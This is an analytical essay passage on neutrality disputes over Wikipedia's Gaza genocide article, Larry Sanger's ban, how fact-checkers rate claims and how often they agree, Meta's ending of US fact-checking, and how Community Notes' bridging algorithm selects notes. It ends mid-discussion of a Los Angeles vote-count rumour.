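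The first editor to reply called Wales's statement a "bad faith read of the community", which had spent dozens of hours on the article and held several formal votes. The latest had reportedly ended less than a month earlier, with about two-thirds in favour of stating the genocide as fact. Another editor asked why Wikipedia should give "obviously partisan" commentators and governments the same weight as largely impartial UN and human rights experts. "Because that's what neutrality demands," Wales answered. He said that major governments, analysts and organisations were debating the issue, and that Wikipedians should document the debate without joining it. The Signpost quotes this exchange in an unpublished draft, which Wales warned might misrepresent his views.

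Other critics attacked Wales personally. The Council on American-Islamic Relations (CAIR), a Muslim civil rights group, and dozens of other organisations protested in a December letter against what they saw as an attempt at censorship. CAIR (2025) accused him of ideological bias and a "potential financial interest" that made him unfit to comment. Even if true, this would not answer his argument, which anyone can compare with the policy. The signatories' more relevant objection was that he had ignored a broad consensus among genocide scholars, human rights organisations and UN experts.

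A year later, the article still has the first sentence Wales wanted to replace, which describes the genocide as fact. The introduction names the bodies that have recognised the genocide and reports Israel's denial further down. It also describes an "increasing consensus" among scholars of genocide and international law, and acknowledges that some academics and countries disagree. The dispute had meanwhile spread to the main article on Israel. According to Heller's *Wikipedia's Israel page now unequivocally states Jewish state is 'committing genocide'*, an edit of 11 December 2025 added to that article's introduction the statement that Israel was committing genocide. The edit remained after a long discussion.

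### Two readings of one policy

Wales and his opponents were applying the same policy but disagreed about whose objections make a claim seriously contested, so he stressed attribution and they stressed due weight.

| | Wales | The editors who opposed him |
|---|---|---|
| Whose disagreement counts | Governments, analysts and organisations, as well as scholars | Mainly scholars, UN bodies and human rights organisations |
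| How the article should open | With a sentence that reports who affirms and who rejects the charge | With the genocide as fact, and Israel's denial later |
| What they fear | An encyclopedia that takes sides | False balance between experts and interested parties |
| A difficult case for them | The Armenian genocide, which Turkey denies | A war that scholars still dispute and a court has yet to judge |

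The editors had the stronger argument about governments. Only about 30 countries formally recognise the Armenian genocide, and Turkey denies it, yet Wikipedia states it as fact because historians overwhelmingly do. If a government's denial were enough to require attribution, any state accused of a crime could obtain more cautious wording by denying it. A state accused of genocide also has an interest in the answer, as do its allies and enemies, so recognition by governments hostile to Israel should count for little as well.

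The comparison with Armenia is limited because historians have had a century to study that case. The experts on Gaza are judging a recent war, partly without access to the orders that would reveal intent, and some of them reject the charge. Even without his point about governments, Wales could have argued that the claim was contested among the people whose opinions the editors cared about. The lack of a court judgment is a weaker argument, because courts are slow and demand strict proof. The International Court of Justice first held a state liable for genocide in November 2026, when it ruled against Myanmar over its treatment of the Rohingya. An encyclopedia that waited for a judgment would have had to call that case an allegation until then.

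Wales weakened his position by accepting the word "equal" in the question about weight. An editor can attribute a claim without suggesting that the two sides are evenly matched. The article could open, for instance, by stating that a UN commission, leading human rights organisations and most scholars of genocide who have addressed the question have concluded that Israel is committing genocide, and that Israel, several other governments and some scholars reject this. Readers would learn which way expert opinion leans and that a dispute remains. This wording seems better than both Wales's sentence and the present one, at least while scholars disagree. Many Palestinians will still hear doubt when a crime they have lived through is attributed to sources, and the list of accusers will sound like a verdict to many Israelis.

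Any such sentence still depends on which experts an editor counts. Asaf Romirowsky, who leads two associations of Middle East scholars, told Jewish Journal that the number of academics speaking of genocide reflected a "Palestinization of the academy". A pro-Israel blogger who edits Wikipedia said that his opponents had "stacked the deck" by excluding pro-Israeli sources while keeping Al Jazeera and the *Guardian*. Sanger makes the same objection to the policy in general. If the objection is right, counting scholars only reproduces their bias, but a charge that a whole field is biased needs more support than a conclusion the critics dislike. The editor experienced in moderating these disputes said that people unhappy with Wikipedia's account are usually unhappy with the academic sources and should try to change those.

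Wales's reading requires an editor only to notice that important parties disagree, while his opponents' reading requires her to decide first which parties are competent and disinterested. But an organised party can exploit Wales's reading much more easily, because it can create disagreement simply by objecting.

Wales also reminded editors that the policy is "non-negotiable" and that their consensus cannot override it. His opponents could agree, since they believed they were following the policy. Wikipedia's editors decide by consensus what the policy requires of a particular sentence, so appealing to its authority leaves the decision with the people Wales was trying to overrule.

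### A standard for every Wikipedia

Wales said in his statement that he had been leading a working group on neutrality. In June 2026 the group proposed a baseline for all language editions, mainly to help small and young Wikipedias. Many of these had no neutrality policy of their own or only linked to the long English one. Risker reports that their leading editors said they lacked the time or experience to write such policies and would find a short text easier to use than a translation.

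The proposed standard requires articles to be "impartial and objective" and to reflect the range of knowledge in reliable published sources. Like the English policy, it states that editor consensus cannot override it. Editors from every edition could comment from 17 June to 15 July.

The standard would not have helped with Gaza. It doesn't mention attribution or due weight, so Wales could cite its requirement of impartiality and his opponents its requirement of reliable sources. A common rule might matter most in the editions whose readers are largely on one side. In December 2023 the Arabic Wikipedia put the colours of the Palestinian flag in its logo and stopped editing for a day in protest at the war. In 2021 the Hebrew Wikipedia had changed "occupation" to "rule" in the title of its article on the West Bank. A dissenting editor in such a community can quote a short standard, but the majority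 will still interpret it. An editor who commented on Risker's article made much the same criticism, writing that consensus "often ends up as a vote", that such votes end differently on different Wikipedias, and that a global policy that again relies on consensus cannot fix this.

### Larry Sanger's campaign and ban

Sanger wanted to change who makes these decisions. He had hardly edited Wikipedia since leaving in 2002, but he returned in the autumn of 2025 with "Nine Theses on Wikipedia", a set of proposed reforms that The Signpost covered that October. He wanted Wikipedia to revive its original neutrality policy, allow competing articles on the same subject, abolish its blacklists of sources, let the public rate articles and stop blocking editors indefinitely. He also wanted its most powerful editors to reveal their names. On 4 November, two days after Wales's statement, he criticised the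 Gaza article for taking "one side in an ongoing dispute" and noted that Israel's government describes its campaign as a legitimate war against Hamas.

With competing articles, one could call the campaign a genocide and another could defend it, so editors wouldn't have to fight over a single opening sentence. But readers would get two one-sided articles and no assessment of how strong each case was, and editors would probably fight over which article appeared first. The proposal about names has a stronger argument, because people with power over a public resource should be accountable, but it is dangerous on this subject. In early 2025 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, was reportedly planning to expose the identities of editors whose work it considered antisemitic.

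The community banned Sanger on 22 June 2026, after the dispute over his proposed WikiProject Intellectual Diversity. In the closing statement, quoted in *An exclusive club* (Bri, Smallbones and colleagues, 2026), ScottishFinnishRadish found general agreement that Sanger had recruited supporters outside Wikipedia and was "not here to constructively build the encyclopedia". Many editors also feared that he was encouraging people to reveal editors' identities. Some had preferred to restrict him to working on articles, but that option did not win enough support.

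In an article in the *Washington Examiner* in July, Sanger called Wikipedia's administrators, who banned him, "an anonymous mob with practically unlimited power". During the discussion he had treated the complaint as a prosecution, with a list of "charges" and "counts". Ilyas Lebleu, an administrator, told 404 Media that this misrepresented an open community discussion as a "pseudo-legalistic process". Lebleu also said they had warned Sanger about similar behaviour two months earlier and that he had ignored them.

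He had some grounds to complain about the procedure. Discussions of this kind should stay open for at least 72 hours, but an administrator banned him sooner. Another administrator restored the ban about ten hours later, once the deadline had passed. The mistake made little difference to the result, but a person facing expulsion has good reason to want charges and a timetable that don't change.

The finding about recruitment is the strongest part of the case against him. Wikipedia's rule against canvassing applies whatever the recruits believe, and the Arbitration Committee had enforced it against pro-Palestinian editors in December 2024. Followers who answered his appeal on X could easily outnumber the few dozen volunteers in a discussion. The finding that he was not there to build an encyclopedia is vaguer. His record of fewer than 20 edits to articles since 2002 supports it, but editors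 could use the same phrase against anyone whose main interest is reforming Wikipedia's rules.

Sanger's supporters did not accept that the ban was about conduct. The *New York Post* cited it in an editorial as evidence that "fanatic editors", possibly working for a state, had taken over Wikipedia, especially on Israel and its war with Hamas. The editors applied the same rule to Sanger's opponents, but the *Post* did not trust them.

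## Professional fact-checkers and the end of Meta's programme in the United States

Wikipedia's editors argue over whether an article should give a verdict at all, but publishing verdicts is the job of professional fact-checkers. They investigate a politician's statement or a claim from social media and report how accurate it is. Snopes began checking rumours in 1994, and FactCheck.org began checking political claims in 2003. PolitiFact and the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker column followed in 2007. From December 2016 Facebook, whose parent company is now Meta, used outside fact-checkers to identify false posts, which it labelled and showed to fewer people. Meta ended the programme in the United States in 2025, although by then there was good evidence that warning labels change what people believe, even people who distrust fact-checkers.

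### How fact-checkers reach a verdict

Fact-checkers start by choosing a claim. Adair (2013), in *Principles of PolitiFact*, says the site's staff ask whether they can verify the statement, whether it is significant, whether others will repeat it, and whether a typical person would hear it and wonder if it is true. They don't check opinions. A later version, PolitiFact's *The Principles of the Truth-O-Meter*, adds that staff try to choose claims from both parties "without keeping count", and more often check the party in power and people who repeatedly mislead. This is reasonable news judgement, but it doesn't produce a fair sample. A tally of PolitiFact's "False" ratings therefore can't show which party lies more, though partisans often use it that way.

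Other organisations choose claims differently. Snopes goes largely by what readers ask about, and FactCheck.org usually drops a claim that turns out to be true, according to Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023) in *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*. These choices affect how common falsehood appears to be. Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *“Fact-checking” fact checkers*, found that Snopes rated 29 per cent of the claims it checked true or mostly true, compared with only 11 per cent at PolitiFact.

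Next the fact-checker has to decide what the claim means. The politician Ben Carson wrote in 2014 that anyone caught in voter fraud should lose his citizenship and be deported. Snopes and PolitiFact later checked whether he had said this about illegal immigrants. Snopes took "anyone" to mean immigrants and rated the claim "Mostly True", while PolitiFact thought the word could cover any American and rated it "Mostly False".

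Fact-checkers also need a rule for what to do when they find no evidence. PolitiFact places the burden of proof on the speaker. In April 2021 Snopes rated "Unproven" a rumour that the rapper DMX had received a Covid vaccine days before his heart attack, and three days later PolitiFact rated it "False". Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to timing, though PolitiFact's rule could have produced it without any new evidence. According to a 2025 critique from AEI, a right-leaning American think tank, "there is no evidence" is an opinion because nobody can search everywhere. That goes too far, since a thorough search that finds nothing is often informative. The critique is more persuasive in its complaint that a FactCheck.org article on tariffs relied on one economist's remark and vague references to others.

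In the last step, a PolitiFact writer recommends one of six ratings, and a panel of at least three editors decides. A "Half True" statement leaves out "important details", while a "Mostly False" one ignores "critical facts", so the editors have to judge whether an omission is critical or only important. A false claim gets the lowest rating, "Pants on Fire", if it is also ridiculous, which has nothing to do with accuracy. FactCheck.org avoids these problems by not using a scale. Its editors call a statement taken out of context "misleading" rather than false, according to the American Press Institute.

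### Whether political claims can be rated

Some political scientists think fact-checking has a more basic problem than the choice of scale. Uscinski and Butler (2013), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, objected that fact-checkers treat a statement containing several facts as if it contained only one, and rate predictions before the events have happened. They traced both habits to an assumption that facts are unambiguous and need no interpretation. A fact-checker who assumes this can't see a politician's claim as one side of a real disagreement about the facts, so if it conflicts with her own view of them, she sees it as a lie.

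PolitiFact openly does the first of these things. Adair explains that when a statement contains two or more assertions, the staff look at each and then rate the whole. Suppose a senator says that crime has doubled and that immigrants are the cause. If only the first claim is true, readers can't tell from a "Half True" rating which claim to believe.

PolitiFact has also rated claims that are closer to classification than to fact. Adair gave "Pants on Fire" to Rick Perry's statement in a 2012 debate that Barack Obama "is a socialist". If socialism means state ownership of industry, Perry was plainly wrong. But many of his supporters used the word to mean high taxes and a large welfare state, and they could take the rating as a judgment on their politics. A better article would have said which definition of socialism made the claim false.

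Legal claims carry a similar risk. Singal, in *Why Would I Possibly Trust Bill Adair Or PolitiFact*, cites PolitiFact's coverage of the 2020 unrest in Kenosha, Wisconsin, as a reason to distrust it. PolitiFact rated false a claim that Kyle Rittenhouse, a 17-year-old who shot three people there, could legally possess his rifle. A judge dismissed the weapon charge in 2021 because of an exception in the statute. The statute was hard to read, and a flat "False" hid that from readers.

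Amazeen (2015) answered in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking* that Uscinski and Butler had generalised from anecdotes, and had drawn some of their examples from organisations that don't check facts regularly or consistently. She offered a study that found a high level of agreement among fact-checkers, and argued that fact-checking has an important role as long as people practise unambiguous deception. Uscinski (2015) replied in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naìve)* that fact-checkers might agree because they share political biases, and that Amazeen had ignored the difference between verifiable facts and contestable claims about causes or the future.

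Each is right about a different group of claims. Fact-checkers can establish whether members of Congress raised their own salaries without a theory of interpretation, and someone should. The claim that a budget will ruin the country is a prediction, which can't be checked in the same way. Uscinski and Butler's examples are good reasons to stop rating predictions, compound statements and political labels, but not to stop checking claims like the one about salaries.

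### How often fact-checkers agree

Researchers have tested Amazeen's claim about agreement several times, with results that seem to conflict. Lim (2018), in *Checking how fact-checkers check*, compared PolitiFact with the *Washington Post* on statements by candidates. The two outlets overlapped on only about one statement in ten. On those, they agreed fairly well about obvious truths and outright falsehoods but much less about statements in the "Half True" to "Mostly False" range. The abstract of her earlier draft, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017), gave a Cohen's kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. She considered this well below what social scientists accept from people coding data.

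The draft also said that the two fact-checkers had given "completely opposite ratings" to 14 of 70 statements, which led to some gleeful headlines. Poynter (2017), the journalism institute that now owns PolitiFact, checked the underlying tables and found no case in which one called a claim true and the other called it false. Lim had split each rating scale in half, so neighbouring ratings on either side of the split counted as opposites. Amazeen, in her work on campaign advertisements, had treated every degree of inaccuracy as the same verdict, which is partly why she found much more agreement than Lim did.

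Markowitz and colleagues found the same pattern in statements Donald Trump made as president. The *Post* had tried to log all his false or misleading claims, and its database included 77 per cent of those that PolitiFact rated "Half True" or worse. The two almost always agreed that a statement was wrong, but their ratings of how wrong it was correlated only moderately, at 0.45. For statements that PolitiFact rated "Half True", the *Post*'s ratings looked almost random. For example, the *Post* gave Trump's claim to have won awards for environmental protection four Pinocchios, its harshest ordinary rating. PolitiFact rated it "Half True" because he had once received an award for donating land in New York State.

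The database contained no statements that the *Post* considered true, so near-total agreement is less impressive than it sounds. As a check, the researchers searched the *Post*'s list of falsehoods for 64 statements that PolitiFact had rated "True" or "Mostly True", and found only one.

Fact-checkers agree more at the ends of the scale because a clear falsehood usually fails on a single point that anyone can look up. A middle rating depends on how much an omission matters, and two careful people can judge that differently. Lim points out that politicians also have a reason to make ambiguous statements, since these are harder to prove false.

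The largest comparison is by Lee and colleagues, who used software to match 749 claims that both Snopes and PolitiFact checked between 2016 and 2022. The two organisations gave 521 of them identical ratings, about 70 per cent. The researchers then read the other 228 pairs to find out why the ratings differed.

| Reason for the different ratings | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Snopes has extra categories, such as "Satire" and "Miscaptioned" | 98 |
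| The two focused on different parts of the claim | 59 |
| The claims were similar but not the same | 57 |
| One checked earlier and could not yet decide | 13 |
| A real contradiction (the Carson case) | 1 |

The low rate of contradiction, one in 749, understates how much the fact-checkers' judgement mattered. One of the 59 pairs with a different focus concerned a rumour that Congress had given itself a 21 per cent pay rise. Snopes rated it "False" because salaries had not changed since 2009. PolitiFact rated it "Mostly False" because the budgets for members' offices had gone up. They agreed on the facts but not on whether the office budgets were relevant, which is the kind of judgement that critics of fact-checking complain about.

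These comparisons leave out claims that only one organisation checked, which are the great majority. Lee and colleagues could match only about 6.5 per cent of the articles. Fact-checkers also offer patchier guidance on broader political questions. *Fact-Checking Polarized Politics* (Marietta, Barker and Bowser, 2015) compared three fact-checkers on three subjects. The fact-checkers agreed that climate change exists but disagreed about the consequences of the national debt, and only PolitiFact had assessed the influence of racism.

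These studies also don't rule out the shared bias Uscinski described, because two people with the same blind spot will agree. Markowitz and colleagues partly addressed this by checking ten statements themselves without consulting any fact-checker. All four agreed on eight, and on the other two one of them was unsure. But four communication researchers may share a political outlook with journalists. Agreement between organisations on different political sides would be better evidence, and left-leaning and right- or centre-leaning fact-checkers have debunked some of the same plain falsehoods.

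### Trust by party

Americans' trust in fact-checkers divides sharply by party. In a 2019 Pew Research Center survey, 70 per cent of Republicans said that fact-checkers tend to favour one side, compared with 29 per cent of Democrats. In *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers*, Martel and Rand (2024) developed a measure of trust in fact-checkers, validated it on 1,000 people, and found that those who leaned Republican trusted fact-checkers less. According to *Warning labels from fact checkers work* (2024), an account from the researchers' own business school, MIT Sloan, this was true whether the fact-checking organisation leaned right or left.

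Republicans who knew more about how journalists produce news, did better on a reasoning test and had stronger web skills trusted fact-checkers even less, so ignorance doesn't explain the partisan gap in trust. Among Democrats these things made no difference. Perhaps well-informed Republicans are better at motivated reasoning, finding grounds to dismiss evidence that doesn't suit them. They may also know more about fact-checkers' real mistakes. A survey taken at one moment can't separate these explanations.

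### Labels and the people who distrust them

Research in the United States has found that conservatives see and share more misinformation. If they ignored warning labels because they distrusted fact-checkers, the labels would be useless for the readers who most often see false posts. Martel and Rand tested whether distrust has this effect by combining 21 experiments with a total of 14,133 participants. Everyone saw a politically balanced mix of true and false news posts. Some, chosen at random, saw no labels, while others saw a warning like Facebook's on most of the false posts. Participants then rated how accurate each headline was or said whether they would share it.

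| | Reduction in belief in false headlines | Reduction in sharing of false headlines |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | 27.6% | 24.7% |
| Those who distrusted fact-checkers most | 12.9% | 16.7% |

The labels reduced belief roughly half as much among the people who most distrusted fact-checkers, but the researchers saw no sign that they backfired. MIT Sloan reports several possible reasons the labels still worked on this group. A label may prompt readers to look at the headline more critically, whoever attached it. People may also avoid endorsing something marked false because it could embarrass them. Or some Republicans may say they distrust fact-checkers because their party's leaders do, without holding the view very deeply.

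The figures fit the second explanation quite well. Labels reduced belief slightly more than sharing among all participants, but reduced sharing more than belief among the most distrustful. Some of these distrustful people may have held back posts they still believed. The gaps are small, though, and what people say they would share in an experiment is only a rough guide to what they share on Facebook.

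Oeldorf-Hirsch, Schmierbach and colleagues (2024), however, found in *The Influence of Fact-Checking Is Disputed!* that marking a political post "confirmed" or "disputed" made no difference by itself. In their two experiments, with 312 and 356 people, participants were more willing to believe a correction when it concerned a politician from the other party. Martel and Rand's result is on balance more reliable, because these experiments were much smaller and "disputed" is a weaker word than "false", since it means only that people disagree about the claim.

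Trusting a fact-check doesn't always change what people do, either. Carson, Gravelle and colleagues (2023), in *Do Brands Matter?*, showed 8,235 Australians a fact-check of a doctored television screenshot from the 2022 election campaign, attributing it to one of four organisations. Trust was generally high, but about a third of participants said they were still likely to engage with the false post. Engagement can include an angry reaction as well as a share, so many of them may not have believed it. Facebook's ranking system may still show a post to more people because of such reactions.

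### A fact-checker with a declared side

Fact-checkers who sign the code of the International Fact-Checking Network, their professional association, promise to be nonpartisan. Lee, Seo and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a fact-checker openly takes a side, in *Partisan Fact-Checkers' Warnings Can Effectively Correct Individuals' Misbeliefs About Political Misinformation*. In April 2024 they recruited 110 liberals and 106 conservatives and showed them six real and six fake headlines as Facebook posts. Half the real headlines and half the fake ones suited liberals, and the rest suited conservatives.

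One group saw no warnings. Another was told that a "Blue Fact-Checker" leaned liberal and often called conservative politicians' statements false. A third was told the opposite about a "Red Fact-Checker". The warnings on the fake headlines were otherwise identical. Participants rated each headline from 1 (very inaccurate) to 7 (very accurate), and the average ratings for the fake ones were as follows.

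| Fake headline | No fact-checker | Fact-checker from the reader's side | Fact-checker from the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suits the reader's politics | 4.24 | 2.64 | 2.81 |
| Goes against the reader's politics | 2.38 | 2.05 | 1.81 |

Readers gave up false stories that suited their politics almost as readily when an avowed opponent corrected them as when an ally did. For false stories that went against their politics, only the opponent's warning made a statistically reliable difference. A conservative who already doubts a story that flatters liberals learns little when another conservative rejects it, but a liberal fact-checker who rejects it is conceding a point against their own side. Among conservatives, the Blue Fact-Checker reduced the average rating of such stories from 2.45 to 1.73. Liberals showed no comparable effect.

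The result is encouraging but applies to a narrow case. Fact-checkers from different parts of the political spectrum had already debunked every fake headline, so the warnings were always right and the facts were fairly clear. The Blue and Red Fact-Checkers were also fictional, so readers had no past work of theirs to resent. A real partisan organisation would choose its own targets, and a reader might accept each correction but notice that they all went against his party.

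### Meta's decision

On 7 January 2025, shortly before Trump's second inauguration, Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said that fact-checkers had been too politically biased and had destroyed more trust than they had created. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said that they had checked too much ordinary political debate and that the programme had become a tool of censorship. Zuckerberg admitted that the company would now catch less of the harmful material. By April, Meta used outside fact-checkers only in other countries. In the United States it was testing Community Notes, a system in which users write the corrections.

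Fact-checkers answered that they had never removed anything. This is consistent with PolitiFact's published principles, under which its staff judged the accuracy of posts and Facebook decided what to do about them. If Meta showed a legitimate opinion to too few people, it was applying a penalty it had designed. The fact-checkers were right that Meta was responsible for the penalty, but that doesn't answer the complaint about bias, because they chose what to check and knew what a "False" rating would do to a post.

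Others defended fact-checking itself. *Some Facts About Fact-Checking* (Barrett, 2025) called it an "imperfect search for truth" and pointed to the false claim that police had waved rioters into the Capitol on 6 January 2021. Steve Hayes, who edits The Dispatch, a conservative site that had belonged to Meta's programme, said it would continue checking facts because the truth matters. The programme also included the conservative Daily Caller's Check Your Fact, and with both outlets taking part, it is harder to describe the whole programme as partisan. Their participation evidently did little to win Republicans over, as one would expect from Martel and Rand's finding about right-leaning fact-checkers.

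The financial effects have been serious. About 160 fact-checking organisations, a third of the world's total, belonged to Meta's programme in early 2025. Those that answered an International Fact-Checking Network survey received on average about 45 per cent of their revenue from the programme. In *2026 census*, Ryan (2026) counted 10 fact-checking projects that started in 2025 and more than 30 that stopped. Logically Facts, based in Ireland, closed after losing funding from Meta and TikTok, and Check Your Fact stopped updating in April 2025. The *Washington Post* ended its fact-checking column after its writer, Glenn Kessler, took a buyout in July. The Dispatch has published hardly any labelled fact-checks since October 2025, though Hayes hopes to resume them.

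Still, 437 projects remained in June 2026, more than twice as many as ten years earlier, and the number in the United States fell only from 65 to 61 during 2025. Some closures had other causes, including cuts by foundations and newspapers. The census also can't show whether Americans now believe more falsehoods. Meta withdrew the labels nationwide, so there was no similar group of American users who still had them for comparison.

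### Why effective labels did not save the programme

Martel and Rand's experiments measured whether people believed a headline after seeing a label, but Zuckerberg's complaint was about whether people accepted the fact-checkers as legitimate. The labels could work on nearly everyone even while a large part of the public wanted them removed. A Republican, for example, can decide that a story is probably false because PolitiFact flagged it and still resent that PolitiFact has the job.

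The programme also helped and penalised different people. Readers who avoided a false belief hardly noticed the help, but people whose posts Facebook labelled and hid noticed at once. If conservatives share more misinformation, an even-handed programme will still penalise them more often. Most people can see only that result, and conservatives may suspect that fact-checkers have defined misinformation to produce it. Mosleh and colleagues tested that suspicion on Twitter users in 2024, and found that conservatives shared more links to low-quality sites even when only Republicans had rated the sites.

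Meta, rather than readers or fact-checkers, decided whether the programme continued, and it had political reasons to please the incoming administration. When asked whether the company was responding to his threats against Zuckerberg, Trump answered, "Probably." His answer is weak evidence of Zuckerberg's motives, but the timing is consistent with it. Organisations that got almost half their income from Meta had little protection when it ended the programme, whereas a newspaper with its own subscribers could have kept its fact-checkers through a change of president.

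More accurate ratings would not have answered the objection that the wrong people were choosing what to check. Fact-checkers could have answered part of it by publishing the claims they considered but chose not to check, along with a count by party. Critics would then have had to argue about particular choices, some of which might have been hard to defend.

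## Community Notes and agreement across political sides

Community Notes, the system that replaced Meta's American fact-checkers, began in January 2021 as a pilot called Birdwatch on Twitter, now X. Users who sign up as contributors write short notes that correct posts or add context, and other contributors rate the notes. X uses a formula that shows a note to everyone only when contributors who usually disagree both find it helpful, which puts into practice Jimmy Wales's early hope for text that opponents could both accept. Nobody at the company has to decide whether a note is true. The notes that appear are generally accurate, and people share a post less once it has one. But about nine in ten notes never appear, and the proportion is higher on the most divisive subjects.

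### How X decides which notes to show

*Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) reports that Twitter at first showed a note if at least 84 per cent of raters called it helpful. Contributors tended to approve notes by people who shared their politics, so a side with enough raters could get its notes shown without convincing anyone else. On 28 February 2022 Twitter switched to a "bridging" algorithm, which looks for agreement between people who usually disagree.

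Contributors rate each note "Helpful", "Somewhat Helpful" or "Not Helpful", and the software counts these as 1, 0.5 and 0. It then searches for the values that best reproduce all the ratings with this formula:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

Leniency is a rater's general tendency to call notes helpful. Each rater and each note also has a viewpoint, a positive or negative number that the software infers from rating patterns alone. The software multiplies the two viewpoints, so the predicted rating rises when they have the same sign and falls when they have opposite signs. Helpfulness is a note's remaining appeal after accounting for leniency and viewpoint, and a note qualifies when its helpfulness reaches 0.40.

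X's live system also ignores notes with fewer than five ratings and raters who have rated fewer than ten notes. It rejects any note whose viewpoint score is 0.5 or more away from zero, according to *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026), which refitted the model on data from June 2026.

In the United States, the inferred viewpoint largely measures left versus right. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, found that 95 per cent of notes on posts by Republican members of Congress fell on one side of zero, while almost the same share of notes on Democrats' posts fell on the other side.

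An invented example shows how the formula works. A politician posts that a bill will cost every family $3,000 a year, but the official estimate is $3,000 over ten years. Contributors propose two notes, and 100 people rate both. Camp A, which opposes the politician, has 88 raters and a viewpoint of +1. Camp B has 12 raters and a viewpoint of −1. The overall mean is 0.3 and everyone's leniency is zero. Each person rates each note either "Helpful" or "Not Helpful".

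| | "He is lying, as his party always does" | "The figure covers ten years, not one" |
|---|---|---|
| "Helpful" ratings from camp A | 88 of 88 | 66 of 88 |
| "Helpful" ratings from camp B | 0 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| Share of all raters | 88% | 75% |
| Note's viewpoint | 0.5 | 0 |
| Note's helpfulness | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Under the old rule (84% of raters) | Shown | Not shown |
| Under the present rule (helpfulness of 0.40) | Not shown | Shown |

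For the first note, the formula predicts a rating of 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 from camp A and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0 from camp B, which matches their actual ratings. The software can't attribute all of camp A's high rating to helpfulness, because it would then predict that camp B liked the note too. Support for the second note doesn't depend on viewpoint, so the software counts everything above the overall mean as helpfulness.

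The software also attributes ratings mainly to viewpoint when either viewpoint or helpfulness could explain them. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) explains that the software penalises large values for both, and that the penalty on helpfulness is five times as heavy. If only camp A had rated the first note, its helpfulness would be about 0.12, a sixth of the amount by which its support exceeded the mean.

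Bertani and colleagues compared 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors from before and after the 2022 change. Contributors' ratings followed party lines less closely afterwards, but a larger share of the ratings they gave one another's notes was negative. Ten outside evaluators judged 80 notes from each period and scored the later ones higher on average, though the difference was small enough that it could be due to chance. The study can't rule out other causes, such as the arrival of new contributors, so it is only modest evidence that the new rule selects better notes.

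### What notes do once they appear

People seem to trust notes more than short warning labels. In an experiment by Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs (2024), 1,810 Americans saw misleading posts with either a short warning label or a note explaining what was wrong. Participants on the left and the right both found the notes more trustworthy. The advantage came mainly from the explanation, not from greater trust in ordinary users as fact-checkers. A professional could have written the same explanation, so the experiment doesn't show that people trust notes because both sides approved them.

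Approval from both sides may still matter for legitimacy. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that in the United States, among posts with proposed notes, a note appeared on 12.9 per cent of those by right-leaning authors and 8.3 per cent of those by left-leaning authors. They could not count posts that had been deleted by their authors. Conservatives can't easily blame this gap on biased judges, as they did with Meta's fact-checkers, because every note that appeared needed support from raters who usually side with conservatives.

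*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), by X's own Community Notes team, reviews research on the accuracy of notes and their effect on sharing. Allen and colleagues checked notes about Covid vaccines and found 97 per cent of them entirely accurate. That is a very good result, but the subject has a large medical literature to consult. Slaughter and colleagues found that reposts fell by 46 per cent after a note appeared, and an earlier paper by Chuai and others estimated that notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62 per cent on average. Users were also more likely to delete their posts if the posts had received notes.

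Most notes arrive too late to have this effect on much of a post's audience. In early 2025, half of the notes that X showed appeared more than 15 hours and 17 minutes after the post, while a typical post gets half its reposts in about six hours. If the rate of reposting halves every six hours, about a sixth of the reposts come after 15 hours. Cutting those by 46 per cent would prevent roughly 8 per cent of the total.

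In March 2025, according to its documentation, X added a delay of at least 30 minutes for every note that qualifies, and up to three hours for notes that another model predicts will lose their status. The delay is meant to allow time for more ratings, so that fewer notes appear and then disappear.

### How one side can block a true note

Up to March 2025, X showed 12 per cent of the notes that called a post misleading. Raters agreed that another 3 per cent were unhelpful, and the remaining 85 per cent never received enough ratings from both sides to establish whether they were helpful. Andreou and Sirivianos used keywords to sort a fifth of the notes in their 2026 data by subject, and the share that X showed varied widely between subjects.

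| Subject | Share of notes shown |
|---|---|
| Scams and fraud | 27.2% |
| Cryptocurrency | 22.2% |
| Ukraine and Russia | 12.6% |
| Guns | 11.3% |
| Covid and vaccines | 9.0% |
| Climate | 8.7% |
| Elections | 7.4% |
| Immigration | 6.7% |
| Israel and Gaza | 6.3% |
| All notes | 10.85% |

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found the same pattern around four national elections. In the weeks around the 2024 American election, X showed 6.9 per cent of election notes and 14.7 per cent of all notes. The gaps in Britain, France and Germany were smaller. These figures don't measure how many good notes X withheld, because people may also write worse notes about subjects that make them angry.

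However, the formula also lets one side block a good note. In the invented example, if everyone in camp A approves a note, its helpfulness reaches 0.40 only if at least 40 per cent of camp B, or five of its twelve raters, also approve. Eight hostile raters out of a hundred can therefore keep the note off the post, however strong its evidence.

Something similar seems to have happened after the primary election for mayor of Los Angeles on 2 June 2026. Screenshots of the Associated Press's running count appeared to show that Spencer Pratt, a conservative candidate, had received none of about 24,000 newly counted votes, but the agency's automatic feed had updated his group of candidates sixty seconds after the others. Across the two updates, he received 21,870 votes, more than either of his main rivals. Bill Essayli, the Trump administration's chief federal prosecutor in the city, reviewed the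 county's records and called the claim false.

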